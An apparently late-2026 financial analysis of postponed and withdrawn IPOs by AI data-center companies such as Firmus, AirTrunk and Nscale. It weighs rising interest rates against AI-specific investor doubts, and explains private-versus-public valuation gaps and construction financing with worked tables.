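Bondholders have a claim ahead of shareholders, so a fund that can buy CoreWeave's debt at a yield of 16% has little reason to accept a smaller expected return on shares in a younger rival, unless it thinks CoreWeave will default. Lenders are also likely to charge the younger company more, which lowers its future profits. *同行IPO集体退潮，Anthropic独闯11月中旬窗口* (张, 2026) describes CoreWeave's share price as a negative reference point for companies about to price their own shares.

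CoreWeave's valuation is a better guide to Nscale's than to SB Energy's. Nscale also rents out computing power, so investors could apply CoreWeave's valuation multiple to it almost directly. SB Energy is a landlord whose tenants bring their own chips, so it does not have to replace the chips when newer ones arrive. A careful investor would therefore not value it like CoreWeave, although it is exposed to the same doubts about AI demand and borrowing.

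The order of events limits what CoreWeave can explain:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September | The Fed raises rates, and Holtec postpones its IPO |
| 21 September | The New York Times reports SB Energy's postponement |
| 29 September | Oura postpones |
| 5 October | The ten-year Treasury yield peaks |
| 9 October | Firmus withdraws |
| 14 October | CoreWeave's shares fall 15.5% |
| 22 October | Reuters reports delays at Switch and Nscale, and that the South Korean AI company Elice has shelved its listing |

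The October crash came too late to have caused the first four postponements and withdrawals, but it could have influenced those of Elice, Switch and Nscale, and SB Energy's second delay. It was not the only cause in Nscale's case, because the company also had to answer comments from SEC staff, according to KSL.

According to the Fed's September minutes, companies that benefit directly from AI construction outperformed the rest of the stock market between the late July and mid-September meetings. This is another reason to doubt that a collapse in AI shares caused the first postponements. Singh, however, said that investors had turned sharply against data centers in the weeks before 16 September. Both accounts could be true if the Fed's group consisted mainly of chipmakers and other equipment suppliers, while shares in data center and nuclear companies were already falling. In that case, investors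 were being selective among AI-related companies, as Goswami claimed.

### Companies outside AI

The Financial Times reported on 4 October that EG Group, Holtec, Oura, SB Energy and Bamboo Insurance had recently postponed their IPOs, according to Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026). Three of the five had little or nothing to do with the AI supply chain. EG Group runs petrol stations and convenience stores, Bamboo sells home insurance, and Oura has only a loose link to AI.

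EG, a chain of petrol stations, is the most useful comparison because it expanded by buying other businesses with borrowed money. If higher interest rates were the main problem, they should have affected EG as much as an indebted data center company, whereas doubts about AI should not have affected it. EG's postponement therefore supports the interest rate explanation, though a single company could have postponed for its own reasons.

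Rising interest rates explain the Bamboo and Oura postponements less well. Home insurance and smart ring businesses do not depend on income 20 years away, so higher rates should have hurt them less than they hurt SB Energy. Oura's sellers also insisted on a price that investors thought too high for a ring maker.

The September minutes contain evidence of a broader problem. Share prices had risen over the year entirely because companies were earning more and analysts expected further growth. Investors were paying less for each dollar of profit, as they usually do when rates rise. Growing profits can offset that for a listed company, but not for a company such as SB Energy, whose profits are years away. This helps explain why new issuers struggled while the stock market was near its record.

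The number of postponements is a poor guide to whether the market was unusually bad, because companies also withdraw IPOs in normal years. Renaissance Capital had forecast 40 to 70 sizable IPOs for the last months of the year. If companies withdraw about 30% of the IPOs they file, as in past years, another 17 to 30 would be withdrawn, or very roughly four to eight a month. The Financial Times listed five postponements from less than a month, which is within that range. However, the newspaper probably named only the best-known ones, and Renaissance Capital separately found that the IPO market had slowed in the third quarter.

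To tell whether the problem was specific to AI, an analyst would need to know how many AI companies and how many other companies had planned an IPO, as well as how many of each stopped. Ten postponements among 12 planned data center IPOs would suggest a much wider problem than ten among 40. The analyst would then have to compare AI companies with other companies that carry similar debts and wait as long for their income. Otherwise, the effect of higher interest rates would look like a loss of faith in AI, because so many of the AI companies that wanted to list were builders with heavy spending ahead of them. The Dealogic figures on newly listed energy companies have this weakness, because such companies tend to need more capital than most.

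A fall in non-AI listings could still be related to AI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that other companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for investors' money and attention, KSL reported. An insurer, for example, could postpone its IPO for that reason regardless of its view of data centers.

The September evidence fits a general rise in the returns investors wanted, which most hurt companies that had debt or expected their income far in the future. The evidence of a problem specific to AI is clearest in mid-October, when CoreWeave's borrowing costs jumped while the government's were easing. Companies that had postponed their IPOs in September to wait for a calmer market then faced both the higher required returns and the AI-specific problem.

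## Firmus, AirTrunk and the gap between private and public valuations

When a company that has raised money privately goes public, its owners are reluctant to sell shares for less than its private valuation. This reluctance affected two data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region in October 2026. Firmus, a young Australian AI cloud company, withdrew its IPO on October 9. A few days later AirTrunk, a much more established operator, postponed the listing of a property trust in Singapore. Below, A$ means Australian dollars, worth about 70 US cents each, and S$ means Singapore dollars.

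### How a private round sets a valuation

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a few investors. It usually negotiates the price with one of them, and the others join on similar terms. If a company with 90 million shares sells another 10 million at $100 each, it raises $1 billion. Newspapers then report that it is worth $10 billion, which is $100 multiplied by all 100 million shares, even though investors paid that price for only a tenth of them.

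A private company needs only a few optimistic investors to get a high price for its shares. Investors who think the shares are worth less stay out, and can rarely bet against the company by short selling. In an IPO, the banks have to fill an order book with many funds, so the price has to be low enough for the least enthusiastic fund whose order they need.

Private investors also tend to buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. Suppose everyone agrees that the company above has an even chance of ending up worth $14 billion or $0.6 billion. The table leaves out the cost of waiting.

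| Outcome | Value of the company | Private investors' 10% | Everyone else's 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $14 billion | $1.4 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Bad | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion, because they are paid first | Nothing |
| Average | $7.3 billion | $1 billion | $6.3 billion |

The private investors paid $1 billion for shares worth $1 billion on average, so they did not overpay. But the whole company is worth $7.3 billion rather than $10 billion. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares at an IPO, which ends their holders' right to be paid first. All 100 million shares are then worth $73 each. A fund that offers $73 is no more pessimistic about the company than the investors who paid $100, because it is buying a share with less protection.

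Some investors also negotiate a ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the IPO price is lower than the price they paid. In this example, the company would have to give them about 4.3 million more shares to bring their holding back to $1 billion. The extra shares would reduce the value of every share to $70, so the other owners would have even more reason to refuse a low IPO price.

Sean (2026) reports in *What Does Firmus Do?* that Firmus promised some of its investors bonus shares if it had not gone public by 30 November. The promise compensated them for delay rather than for a low price, but it too made their shares worth more than ordinary ones.

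### A small business with large plans

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine Bitcoin, and moved it into AI data centers in 2024. The company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data halls it owns or leases, and rents the computing power to Meta and OpenAI. Its multi-year contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

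In the year to June 2026, Firmus had revenue of $50.8 million and lost $68.2 million. Its two working sites had a capacity of about 46 megawatts, 42 of them in Melbourne and the rest in Singapore. Five more projects, in Tasmania, Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam, were to add about 865 megawatts. By Sean's count, about 5% of the combined capacity was running.

| | Capacity | Share of total |
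|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, running | 42 megawatts | 4.6% |
| Singapore, running | About 4 megawatts | 0.4% |
| Under construction or planned | About 865 megawatts | 95% |

The Tasmanian projects may have been running late. Aurora Energy (2026), a Tasmanian electricity retailer, announced in March that Firmus would increase its power use there to as much as 104 megawatts from November. In mid-November, Sean still listed Tasmania among the places where Firmus would open "soon". Two of Firmus's Tasmanian sites had also met local opposition, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026).

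Firmus planned to borrow around US$30 billion to build its data centers. Each percentage point of interest on that debt would cost US$300 million a year, about six times Firmus's latest annual revenue. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) gives the cost of the whole plan as US$51 billion in one place and A$51 billion in another. The Australian dollar figure fits better, because the debt and the US$5 billion Firmus sought from its IPO add up to about A$50 billion.

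Like CoreWeave, Firmus has to pay for chips before its customers pay it. It had committed to buy $8.3 billion of chips for Batam alone, with up to $550 million of prepayments due by December. It had also signed customer contracts, but their value is unclear. The directors' letter in its annual accounts gave $19.4 billion, while the offer document reportedly gave $72.8 billion. Contracts signed after the accounts closed may explain part of the difference.

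### From A$1.85 billion to A$44 billion in a year

| Date | Valuation | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Around October 2025 | A$1.85 billion | Private valuation |
| April 2026 | $5.5 billion, or about A$8 billion | Private round of $505 million |
| August 2026 | Over $10.5 billion, or about A$15 billion | Private round of $2 billion |
| Early October 2026 | A$43.7 billion | IPO price of A$11 a share, never completed |

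The American investment firm Coatue led the April round, and Nvidia took part (Joshi, 2026, *Australian AI Startup Firmus Raises $505 Million in NVIDIA-Backed Round*). Both invested again in August, alongside Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*).

Nvidia's participation makes these valuations harder to interpret. Firmus spends much of the money it raises on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from its investment even if Firmus's shares do poorly. A pension fund that buys the same shares profits only if they rise or pay dividends, so it should be willing to pay less.

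The planned IPO grew along with the valuation. *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026) reported that in April Firmus had been considering a $2 billion IPO, and that by mid-September it wanted up to $5 billion. At A$11 a share, the IPO would have raised about A$7.1 billion and made Firmus one of the 20 or so most valuable companies on the Australian exchange. The A$43.7 billion valuation was about 600 times Firmus's annual revenue, whereas Oura, which investors thought expensive, had sought nearly ten times its own.

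Public investors refused an IPO valuation almost three times Firmus's last private one, set in August, and no private investor had paid that much either. Some of the increase was the money the IPO would have raised, which would have belonged to the company. If all the shares on offer were new, the existing business was priced at about A$36.6 billion, still 2.4 times the August valuation. The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) is therefore only partly right to blame the gap between private valuations and public markets.

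Some fund managers would probably have refused the August price too. Jun Bei Liu of the Australian fund manager Ten Cap thought Firmus should be worth less than A$10 billion, according to 杨 in *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*. Morgan Stanley, one of the four banks managing the IPO, had suggested A$93 billion to A$130 billion. The bank had an interest in a successful sale, but one might also expect a ninefold difference when 95% of a company's capacity is not yet running. The disagreement may have been almost entirely about Firmus's future rather than its existing business. 杨 adds that the sellers justified the price with unusual measures such as "EV+1/EBIT+2", which appears to compare a company's value a year ahead with its operating profit two years ahead.

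### Five days in October

Firmus fixed its price at A$11 before it had finished collecting orders. Unlike Oura and Holtec, it had no range within which it could adjust the price.

Firmus had also set aside about half of the IPO for existing investors, as iTnews' *Australia's Firmus to allocate half of IPO to existing investors* reported. That left around A$3.5 billion of shares for new investors to buy. This made the IPO easier to sell, but orders from existing investors are weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than orders from new ones, because an existing investor who buys more shares at A$11 can also value their old ones at A$11.

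The trouble began on Tuesday 6 October, when Greg Boorer, the founder of the data center company CDC, revealed that CDC had abandoned a partnership with Firmus because the two sides were "misaligned". The partnership, Project Southgate, was to have built 1.6 gigawatts of capacity across Australia for A$73 billion, almost twice everything else Firmus planned. Curtis, the chief executive, said both companies had agreed earlier in the year not to go ahead. Firmus had raised its April round partly on the basis of Southgate, so funds had reason to question how certain its other plans were.

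By Wednesday night the banks were considering a cut to A$9. The next day, the Australian press reported a price of about A$8.25, a quarter below the original. That price would have valued Firmus at around A$33 billion, still more than double its August valuation. Funds that had seen the price drop twice in two days also had good reason to wait for a third cut.

Investors who could not yet trade Firmus shares sold shares in Maas Group, an industrial company that supplied Firmus and owned 3.2% of it. Maas shares fell more than 20% on Thursday. Rob Talevski, who runs the Australian arm of the broker WeBull, told the news agency AAP, "Clearly, demand's not there."

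Firmus withdrew on Friday 9 October, two weeks before its shares were due to start trading. Its board blamed market volatility and said the available terms "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the company's business". The market had become harder, as the ten-year Treasury yield had peaked that Monday. But investors were still refusing the offer after a 25% discount, which the price and the CDC news explain better than volatility does.

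The underwriters and brokers had said that investor interest was "well in excess of the offer size". That may have been true at the time, since funds could still cancel their orders later. Later in October the Australian financial regulator, ASIC, was talking to bankers about the failed IPO but had not opened a formal investigation, according to iTnews' *ASIC talking to bankers over failed Firmus IPO*.

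### Back to private investors

On the day it withdrew its IPO, Firmus was negotiating with existing investors to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in shares, debt or both, according to 钛媒体's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. This was roughly what those investors had already planned to spend on half of the IPO, which would have been $2.5 billion. Later that month, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported.

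Any new valuation from these talks will again depend on a few buyers, one of which is also Firmus's main supplier. That valuation will not show whether public investors would have paid A$15 billion.

In mid-November Firmus was still looking for private money, with its chip prepayments about to fall due. It had no new IPO under way as the 30 November deadline approached, so it probably went into December owing some investors their bonus shares. Unlike Oura's owners, who could wait without losing much, Firmus gave up cash it needed within weeks. Refusing A$8.25 makes sense only if the board expected private investors to pay more, or if the banks could not find enough buyers at that price either.

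### AirTrunk, a company with tenants

AirTrunk's trouble suggests that investors objected to more than unfinished projects, since it already runs data centers in Australia, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Its tenants are mainly large cloud companies. The American investment firm Blackstone and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments bought it in 2024 for A$24 billion, at the time the largest data center purchase on record.

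Blackstone planned to list a real estate investment trust (REIT) holding some of AirTrunk's completed data centers, rather than AirTrunk itself. A REIT owns property, collects rent and pays most of what remains after costs and interest to its investors, who hold units that trade like shares. Singapore gives a REIT favorable tax treatment if it pays out at least 90% of its taxable income. Because a REIT keeps so little of its income, it cannot grow much without borrowing or selling new units, and people buy it mainly for the regular payments.

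Those buyers therefore compare a REIT's yield, its yearly payout divided by its price, with the yield on safer government bonds. The difference has to compensate them for the risk that a tenant leaves, rents fall or the units become hard to sell. Rents may also rise, unlike a bond's fixed payments, so buyers will accept a smaller difference if they expect growth.

AirTrunk's REIT was to raise about $1.5 billion. Its owners had planned to start the roadshow in early October with a yield of 5.5%, and considered raising that to about 6% when investors hesitated, according to 金融界's *AirTrunk推迟新加坡15亿美元REIT IPO至明年* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield closed at 5.22% on 13 October, so even the higher yield would have been only about 0.8 percentage points above that of ten-year Treasuries.

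The table shows the price at which a unit that pays $5.50 a year offers each yield.

| Yield | Price of the unit | Yield above a 5.22% Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $100.00 | 0.28 points |
| 6% | $91.67 | 0.78 points |
| 6.76% | $81.36 | 1.54 points |

The last row matters most. In late February, when the Treasury yield was 3.96%, a REIT yielding 5.5% would have offered 1.54 percentage points more than Treasuries. To offer the same margin in October, AirTrunk's owners would have had to cut the price by about 19%, but raising the yield to 6% meant a cut of only about 8%. Singapore's government bonds usually yield less than American ones, so the offer may have looked somewhat better to local investors than to global funds.

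Debt made the problem worse, because higher rates reduced what the REIT could pay while increasing what investors wanted. In September AirTrunk was seeking a S$1.6 billion loan to go with the listing, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s AirTrunk seeks S$1.6 billion loan for Singapore IPO* (2026). Every extra percentage point of interest on that loan would take S$16 million a year out of the money available for payouts.

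AirTrunk put the listing on hold because of market conditions, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters (AsiaOne, *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports*, 2026). On the day the news came out, Asian shares had fallen to their lowest in more than two months (The Business Times, *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk delays Singapore Reit IPO amid AI stock sell-off, sources say*, 2026). CoreWeave's crash came a day later, so it cannot have caused the delay. The owners now aim to list in the first or second quarter of 2027.

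### Price and interest rates

杨 argues that the Firmus deal failed because of its valuation and the AirTrunk deal because of interest rates. The distinction is useful but too sharp, since a buyer who wants a higher yield is asking for a lower price. The deals differ in how far apart the two sides were on price. A price cut of about a fifth would have given AirTrunk's buyers the premium over Treasuries that they could have had in February. Firmus would have needed a cut of more than three quarters to reach Liu's figure of A$10 billion.

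AirTrunk's owners also had a private valuation to protect. A public price for some of its data centers would have given investors a basis for valuing the rest, and Blackstone would have had trouble defending a higher valuation. The tenants keep paying rent while Blackstone waits.

AirTrunk's part of the market had enough tenants. Goldman Sachs analysts expected Australia and New Zealand to be 0.7 gigawatts short of data center capacity by 2030, and considered financing, rather than demand, the main constraint. Banks that arrange such financing have reason to be optimistic about demand, but AirTrunk's full buildings support the analysts' view. Firmus was riskier and harder to value because it was unfinished, but that cannot fully explain the October postponements, since AirTrunk was already collecting rent and also had to postpone.

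Another case from the same week supports the interest rate explanation. Vitro, the data center business of the Philippine telecom company PLDT, postponed a REIT listing in the Philippines until 2027, citing market conditions and rising rates. Companies tend to blame the market, as Oura did, but higher bond yields should hurt income trusts in particular, and two in different countries postponed their listings.

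### Elice

The South Korean company Elice shelved its listing on the night of 21 October, a week after CoreWeave's shares fell, and set no new date. KSL called it an "AI chip startup" and named it among companies facing higher interest rates and falling AI shares, but gave no reason specific to Elice. The description could fit a company that designs chips or one that rents out computing on them. A chip designer would be close to the top of the AI supply chain, where Goswami thought investors were still buying, while a company that rents out computing would be another AI cloud company in trouble after CoreWeave. Until Elice's business and its reasons for shelving the listing are clearer, it adds little to the evidence from Firmus and AirTrunk.

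## Nscale and how a company pays for construction without an IPO

Nscale, a London AI cloud company, needs money from an IPO to pay for construction, as SB Energy and Firmus did. It filed publicly on 18 September to list on the New York Stock Exchange. It estimated in its prospectus that one campus alone needs at least $30 billion more, so its case shows how postponing an IPO affects construction.

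Nscale split off from a cryptocurrency mining business in early 2024, according to 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO 拟募资最高30亿美元 Anthropic豪掷450亿美元锁定算力* (2026). A private share sale in March 2026 valued it at about $14.6 billion, and it hoped to raise up to $3 billion in its IPO.

### The order in which the money arrives

An AI cloud company usually pays for a new site in four steps, though they often overlap:

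1. A customer signs a contract to rent computing power for several years.
2. Shareholders put in money, which pays for land, design, deposits on equipment and early building work.
3. Lenders supply most of the rest, with the customer's future payments and the chips as security.
4. The company finishes the buildings, installs the chips and repays the loans out of what the customer pays.

Lenders want shareholders' money in the project because shareholders take the first losses. If a site costs $10 billion and lenders supply $8 billion, the site can lose a fifth of its value before the lenders lose anything. Lenders also want to know that the company can finish the site, because a half-built data center earns nothing and is hard to sell. A shortage of share capital can therefore delay a much larger loan.

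The table applies this to a $30 billion site and to the $3 billion Nscale hoped to raise. The percentages are illustrative.

| Part of the cost lenders will cover | Shareholders' money needed for a $30 billion site | Construction that $3 billion from shareholders can support |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| 90% | $3 billion | $30 billion |

If lenders cover 80% of construction costs, Nscale can borrow four dollars for every dollar it raises from shareholders. Without the $3 billion from its IPO, it would also lose $12 billion in loans.

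Nscale has already borrowed this way for smaller sites. On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced a loan of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and another of up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. Both are "delayed draw" loans, which the borrower takes in stages as it needs the money. They mainly pay for chips, networking and cooling equipment.

Both loans received investment-grade ratings, although Nscale had lost more than $1 billion in the previous six months. One reason is that the borrower on the Texas loan is a separate company that Nscale set up for that site. Such a company normally holds the chips and the customer contract, so lenders can judge the project on its own and take its assets if it fails.

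The Madison loan comes to about $30 million per megawatt of capacity and the Texas loan to less than $7 million per megawatt, so Nscale probably needs other funding for much of the equipment in Texas.

### Revenue, debt and contracts

Nscale amended its prospectus on 12 November to add preliminary figures for the nine months to September. Dina (2026) reports the main ones in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. Subtracting the first-half figures from these gives the third-quarter figures.

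| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months of 2026 | Nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140.6 million | $166.9 million | $307.5 million | $21.3 million |
| Net loss | $1.02 billion | About $670 million | $1.69 billion | $433.3 million |

Nscale earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half, but it still lost about $4 for every dollar of revenue.

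Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. If Nscale had drawn the two August loans in full by then, those loans and the $2.36 billion of convertible notes it sold in September would account for nearly all of the increase.

Nscale reported $105.8 billion of contracts in November, up from $38 billion at the end of 2025. Only $6.4 billion of the November total, or 6%, came from contracts it described as active. Most of the rest depends on data centers Nscale has not finished. The Information covered this weakness in *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*.

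In September, Nscale told investors that it could bring in about $18.1 billion a year, with an adjusted profit of $13.6 billion, according to TechFeed. Nscale called these figures illustrative and assumed it would deliver on every long-term contract it had signed. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $33 million.

### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic accounts for 42% of the $105.8 billion. In August it agreed to rent computing power for six years at Monarch, Nscale's campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Aker, a Norwegian investment group that owns shares in Nscale, confirmed the contract in a regulatory announcement. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* puts the capacity at about 460 megawatts.

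The $44.6 billion in Nscale's filing is a maximum across four contracts. The payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping the service available, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Under one of the contracts, payment also depends on Anthropic formally accepting the capacity.

Nscale disclosed that Anthropic can end the Monarch contract if Nscale fails to get financing or bring the project into service on time, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

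Anthropic has good reason to want these rights, since it needs the computing power by a certain date and has to be free to rent elsewhere if Nscale cannot build. But the rights make it harder for Nscale to borrow, because lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and Anthropic can leave if Nscale does not get the loans. A lender could ask Anthropic to give up its right to leave over financing once the loans are signed, but the lender would still bear the risk that Nscale finishes late.

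A rough calculation shows that the contract leaves Nscale little margin. Suppose Nscale spends $30 billion, borrows $24 billion of it at 8% and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over the contract's six years. Suppose also Anthropic pays the maximum and Nscale keeps 75% of it after running costs, as in the illustrative numbers it gave investors.

| Over six years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | $44.6 billion |
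| Left after running costs | $33.5 billion |
| Loan repayments and interest | $31.2 billion |
| Left for shareholders, before tax | $2.3 billion |

Shareholders put in $6 billion and get back $2.3 billion. To recover the rest and make a profit, they depend on what the site earns after Anthropic's six years, when the buildings and power supply should still be useful but the chips will be old. Their return improves if some of the $30 billion also pays for capacity that Nscale can rent to others. Nscale plans to deliver up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028, more than four times what Anthropic has reportedly rented.

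In March Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts of capacity at Monarch. Such letters usually do not commit the customer to buy. According to a Semafor report that TechFeed relayed, Microsoft pulled out during the summer after reviewing its data center plans, and Google turned down the capacity before Anthropic took it.

### From September to March

Nscale postponed its IPO twice. On 22 October, Reuters reported that the company had moved it to later in 2026, partly to answer comments from SEC staff. A few days earlier, Wheatley (2026) had reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft had cancelled a UK data center project with Nscale.

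The Telegraph reported on 10 November that executives were considering delaying Nscale's IPO until 2027 (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*). Nscale amended its prospectus two days later, which kept the IPO possible. By 3 December the IPO date had moved to the first quarter of 2027, most likely March.

SEC comments can explain a delay of a few weeks, but not the move to 2027. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) cites weaker investor confidence in AI construction and obstacles at Nscale's sites in the UK and Norway as reasons.

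Price was probably the largest obstacle. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Nscale could have gone public in that range without falling below its last private valuation.

The investors' offer was less generous than it looks. Nscale's convertible notes will turn into shares worth at least $3.7 billion when the company goes public. If the investors' range included those shares, they valued the rest of the company at about $12 billion to $15 billion, roughly the same as in March. They seem to have added almost nothing to their valuation for the tens of billions of dollars of contracts Nscale had signed since then.

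The delay also changed what Nscale told investors about its cash. It had previously said that its resources would last at least 12 months. In November it wrote in its prospectus, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, also reported that Nscale would need more financing for 2027. Both statements could have been true when Nscale made them, because a company can have enough money to run its existing sites but not enough to build new ones. However, the new wording replaced the old, which suggests that Nscale had less financial room than before.

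Switch, a data center operator, also moved its IPO to later in 2026, according to KSL. It had filed only confidentially, so the public cannot see its accounts or tell which projects were waiting for the money. Even with a one-week roadshow after the 15-day wait, Switch would have to file publicly by about 9 December to finish the IPO in 2026.

### Other ways to raise the money

Nscale raised $3.36 billion in September by selling convertible notes, which turn into shares when the company goes public. The hedge fund Third Point led the sale, and the total included $1 billion that Nvidia was to pay in mid-November. Nvidia's full commitment was $2 billion, according to the amended prospectus.

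*Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the notes convert at a double-digit percentage discount to the IPO price. If the discount is 10%, an investor who paid $90 gets shares worth $100. On $3.36 billion of notes, that would cost the other shareholders about $370 million. The conversion price stops rising once Nscale's valuation passes $30 billion, so at a $35 billion valuation the cost would be about $1 billion.

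A low IPO price also hurts existing shareholders by giving noteholders a larger share of the company. If the notes convert at a 10% discount to the IPO price, noteholders would own about 12% of Nscale at a valuation of $30 billion, but 21% at $17.5 billion. This gives Nscale's owners another reason to hold out for a higher price. While they wait, the notes remain debt, so lenders who want to see more shareholders' money may not count them toward it.

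**Private share sales.** Nscale could sell more shares to a few investors, as Firmus tried to do after its IPO failed. If Nscale were valued at $30 billion after the sale, investors who bought $3 billion of new shares would own 10% of the company. At $17.5 billion, they would own 17%. Private buyers often ask for extra protection. Nvidia, for example, agreed to buy SB Energy's shares at 90% of their IPO price.

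Relying on Nvidia for more money has become riskier for Nscale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day Nscale amended its prospectus, and venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals, Dina reports. Nvidia also has not promised to supply Nscale with chips first or at a better price.

**Secured loans and private credit.** In private credit, investment funds lend directly to a company in place of banks or bond buyers. Nscale could offer these funds the same security it gave for its August loans. It did not publish the interest rates on those loans, but the loans' ratings suggest the rates were far below the 16% yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October. The main drawback is that the lenders have first claim on the chips and the rent, which leaves less security for anyone who lends to Nscale later. Nscale would also still need share capital, because the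 lenders want shareholders to put in money too.

A company can fund construction by offering customers a discount for paying early. If Anthropic paid one year's rent, about $7.4 billion, a year in advance and wanted a return of 8%, Nscale would receive about $6.9 billion and give up about $550 million. This could suit both companies if Anthropic, which had just completed a record IPO, can raise money more cheaply than Nscale. But Anthropic would then be lending to a company that might not finish the site, and it negotiated its right to leave to avoid that kind of risk.

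A company can raise money by selling a finished data center and renting it back. If the buyer of a $1 billion building wants a 6% yield, the company has to pay $60 million a year in rent. AirTrunk's owners tried something similar with their planned trust, but buyers wanted a higher yield. Nscale has few finished sites to sell because most of its contracts are for data centers it has not completed.

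Nscale has already slowed hiring until it completes its IPO. It could save far more cash by slowing construction, but it would then collect rent later and might miss the dates in its contracts. If it gave up the Anthropic project, it would no longer have to raise the $30 billion, but it would lose more than two fifths of the contracts it has been using to persuade investors.

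## Why Anthropic and SoftBank still raised money

While Nscale was looking for up to $3 billion to help build a campus for Anthropic, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO. SoftBank borrowed $11.1 billion in the same month that investors turned down shares in its subsidiary SB Energy. Both deals seem to support the other half of Goswami's claim, that the investments closest to AI were holding up. But SoftBank paid the highest interest rates in its history, and Anthropic first gave up the $2 trillion valuation discussed in early October.

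### SoftBank's junk bonds

Goswami relied on a Bloomberg report of 22 September that SoftBank's bonds had drawn over $20 billion of early interest. Within two days SoftBank had sold $11.1 billion of them, the largest junk-bond sale by any company, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). The French telecoms company Numericable set the previous record, $10.9 billion, in 2014.

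| Amount | Term | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.5 years | 8.625% |
| $4.5 billion | 5.5 years | 9.25% |
| $4.5 billion | 7.5 years | 9.75% |
| €500 million | 4 years | 7.125% |
| €500 million | 6 years | 8% |

The interest comes to about $1 billion a year. In June 2021 SoftBank sold similar bonds at rates between 2.125% and 5.25%. Google's parent, Alphabet, offered only 5.2% this August on a bond due in 2033, according to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026).

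SoftBank raised money because it paid what lenders asked, even though early interest was less than twice the amount of debt it sold. Oura had orders for about five times the shares it was offering, but it postponed its IPO because its owners refused the price that funds offered.

SoftBank has committed $64.6 billion to OpenAI. It used to fund such investments by selling shares in other companies, including Nvidia and T-Mobile US. Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank business that manages its Vision Funds, told Reuters that the group now borrows because it does not want to sell assets it expects to keep rising. Borrowing leaves SoftBank better off than selling only if those assets gain more than the bonds cost.

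### What a lender has to believe

A bond buyer can accept a company that a share buyer refuses, because the bond buyer needs the company to repay its debt, while the share buyer needs its shares to gain value. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of stakes in AI businesses and owes $30 billion. If the stakes lost half their value, they would still cover the debt, but the value left for shareholders would fall from $70 billion to $20 billion.

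| Later value of the stakes | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |

Investors disagree widely about what AI companies are worth, which makes their shares harder to sell than their bonds. One investor may think the stakes are worth $150 billion and another $50 billion, but both can lend on the same terms because both expect the company to repay in full. They will not agree on a price for the shares, which, after debt, are worth six times as much to the first investor as to the second.

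Lenders give up the gains in return for this protection, but at 9.75% interest they do not give up much. A lender who reinvests the interest at the same rate will double their money by the time SoftBank's longest dollar bonds come due.

SoftBank is riskier than the company in the example. Its stakes in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm make up three quarters of its assets, according to Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights. It has borrowed against both stakes, and those lenders have first claim on them. But Arm trades on an exchange, so SoftBank can sell Arm shares if it needs cash. An S&P analyst thought Arm's strong share price had protected SoftBank's credit quality from immediate damage when OpenAI delayed its IPO.

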